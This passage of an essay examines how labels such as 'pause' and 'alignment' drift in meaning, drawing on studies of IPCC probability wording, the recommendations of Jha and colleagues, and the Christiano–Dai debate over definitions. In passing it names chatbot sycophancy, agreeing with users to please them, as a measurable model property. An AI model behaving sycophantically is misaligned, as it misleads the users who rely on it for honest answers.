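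When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the official range. Numbers in the text reduced this to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the official limit. The table alone helped much less. The volunteers also gave a lowest and a highest value for each phrase. For the four main phrases, only 6% of these ranges lay wholly within the official one among people who had just the words, compared with 14% among people who had the table.

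*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). The share of answers that matched the official meaning rose from 27% with the words alone in the text to 40% with numbers beside them. The pattern was stable across languages, but even with the numbers, most answers fell outside the official range.

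Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested another set of official definitions in *Verbal probabilities* and found a larger effect. They showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and compared the probability range each person gave with the official one. If someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

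| What readers had | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 32% |
| A link to the table of definitions | 39% |
| Numbers that appeared when they pointed at the phrase | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the phrase | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link opened the table. Those who did still had an overlap of only 44%, perhaps because they looked at it for just two of the eight sentences on average. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 people and a NATO standard, in which numbers again improved agreement, whether they accompanied the words or replaced them.

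Not everyone at the IPCC saw a need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the 2014 results, quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary. He said policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and raised no serious objection. That is weak evidence, because people who misread a word seldom realize it, a problem Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication".

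The IPCC's official definitions caused part of the confusion, because most people use "very likely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does. When Budescu and others derived new ranges from the way Americans used the phrases, British and Australian readers' answers matched the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. A definition close to ordinary usage therefore helped about as much as printing the numbers. Basing a definition on ordinary usage is less promising for "pause", because people already use the word in different ways.

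The advice about where to put a definition carries over most easily to strategy labels. Many readers of *The Singapore Consensus*, for example, will never look at its glossary. A writer who means a six-month halt should therefore write "six-month" next to "pause" wherever the length matters.

The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. A pause has six components, so it is harder to define in brackets than a probability, which is a single number. The IPCC can also decide what its own phrases mean, but nobody has that authority over "pause". Budescu and colleagues give an example closer to a strategy label, the statement that a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current is very unlikely. Readers could agree on a number for "very unlikely" and still differ about what counts as large or abrupt. They advised writers to define such events precisely, but their experiment tested only the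 numbers.

Readers' motives may also affect how they interpret a label. Budescu suspected that some participants had let their beliefs about the climate influence their answers, although he had asked them not to. People who distrust AI companies, or who work for them, could similarly let their views influence how they read a proposal, even when it includes a definition.

### Five recommendations to researchers

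Jha and colleagues follow their analysis of the three concepts of alignment with five recommendations. They want researchers to distinguish goals for society from properties of models. For example, "gradual disempowerment" is an outcome for society, while sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, is a property of a model that researchers can measure. Less sycophantic chatbots might protect people from delusions, but they might also give developers power to override what users believe, which could make disempowerment worse. A researcher who measures a fall in sycophancy and reports it as progress against disempowerment is therefore adding a forecast to the result.

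They also ask researchers to acknowledge differences in method. Work on AI takeover and predictions about how a recommendation system will change society both involve speculation. The work on takeover speculates more boldly, and critics often dismiss it as speculation.

Third, they recommend that papers state what is being aligned and to what, and that large conferences have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment. They cite a 2025 analysis in which papers on AI ethics and papers on AI safety tended to cite their own side. That shows there are two communities, but separate reviewers could drive them further apart, and a reviewer from the other community may be the most likely to notice that a word has two meanings.

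The fourth practice is to use qualified terms. An experiment on today's models might test for "preference alignment", meaning that a model has something like preferences that meet a chosen standard. A critic can then doubt that the model has preferences without arguing about takeover. Jha and colleagues want people to distinguish the sources of harm just as carefully. A face-recognition system may harm dark-skinned people because its training data included too few of them, or because police misuse it. Better data would address only the first problem, and a more accurate system might be more useful to police who misuse it.

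Finally, researchers should explain the different concepts to policymakers and other outsiders, and show what is at stake in rival concerns, even those they find unconvincing. All five recommendations rest on argument and examples. The paper's wording also shows how easily a label's content shifts, because its abstract gives a different third recommendation, which is to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the measurable stand-ins used in experiments.

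### Dates and restatements

Showing when a definition was written can settle disputes about which usage came first. Arbital, the site with Yudkowsky's broad definition of alignment, did not date its pages, and the main public web archive had no copy from before late 2017. Christiano therefore thought at first that the page was later than his own narrower usage. He changed his mind after Dai, who had a screenshot of a January 2017 edit, corrected him. A visible date would have prevented that part of their argument.

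Version numbers also limit confusion about documents whose owners revise them, as Anthropic's change logs show, although people who cite Anthropic's policy often leave the number out. For a slogan, which has no versions, the nearest equivalent is to name a dated text, such as "the pause in the March 2023 letter".

Before criticising an opponent's proposal, a debater can restate it in their own words and ask whether the opponent accepts the description. Christiano did something like this when he and Dai misunderstood each other about what an AI's operator "wants". He asked whether their whole difference was between doing what a person wants and satisfying the person's true values. If so, he wrote, they had only a communication difficulty. Dai replied that this was a big part of it, and that he might once have known what Christiano meant and forgotten. They still disagreed about how urgent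 the remaining problems were.

One good exchange can't show how often the practice works. It is harder to use with a movement than with a person, because nobody can accept a restatement on behalf of everyone who wants a pause. A critic in 2023 could have restated Manheim's moratorium accurately and still have missed the views of participants who wanted to go back to before GPT-4. And someone who benefits from a vague label has a reason to reject every restatement.

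### What the practices cost

Stating a position precisely takes more words. The invented agreement above uses about 90 words to replace an 11-word slogan, still leaves several terms undefined, and would rally few people.

Specifying a slogan's components can also break up a coalition. Suppose that each of the six components, once specified, is acceptable to 80% of the slogan's supporters, and that their objections are unrelated. Only about 26% would then accept the whole proposal (0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26). In practice objections overlap, so the loss would usually be smaller. The people who leave may never have wanted the same policy as those who stay, and a campaign that needs a specific law should learn this early. But a coalition that keeps its wording vague sometimes lasts long enough to agree on details, as governments did after the climate treaty of 1992.

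The meanings of new labels also change. "Pacing" was supposed to be clearer than "pause" but had several meanings within months. Christiano had already changed the terms on his blog several times at other people's request, and he complained to Dai that such changes made everything more confusing. A new name is therefore worth introducing only if many people are likely to adopt it.

Whoever writes a definition also gains some power over what other people discuss. Dai felt that using Christiano's definition made him seem to accept Christiano's view of which problems mattered, even when everyone knew whose definition it was. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities. People who write definitions can also have money at stake. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Irregular, one of the companies behind it, sells security tests and audits and could profit if governments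 and companies adopted some of the recommended standards. Reviewers with no financial interest checked the text, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who drafts definitions for a whole field.

| Practice | Kind of drift or confusion addressed | Evidence that it helps | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a qualifier | New users give a word another meaning | "Intent alignment" lasted among specialists, but the plain word stayed ambiguous | The qualifier can acquire several meanings |
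| Writing out the six components | Strong and weak versions, deliberate vagueness, compound labels | Individual cases, such as Manheim's reader | Length, and supporters who leave |
| Shared definition in a reference document | Different groups use one word in different ways | Weak, since many readers don't open a separate table | Someone has to choose the definition |
| Numerical threshold in law | Disagreement over what a legal term covers | SB 53 gives a clear test, but some leading models already fall below it | The threshold ages, and changing it may take a new law |
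| Definition printed beside the word | Readers give a defined word their own meaning | Strong for probability phrases: matching answers rose from 27% to 40% in the 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues | Repetition, and labels with too many components to fit |
| The five recommendations of Jha and colleagues | Several concepts of alignment in use at once | Argument and examples | Separate reviewers could divide the field further |
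| Dates and version numbers | An owner changes the text under an unchanged title | The Arbital page and Anthropic's policy | People leave the date out, and slogans have no versions |
| Restating the opponent's proposal | Old objections reused against a new proposal | Individual exchanges, such as the one between Christiano and Dai | Time, and the need for a cooperative opponent |
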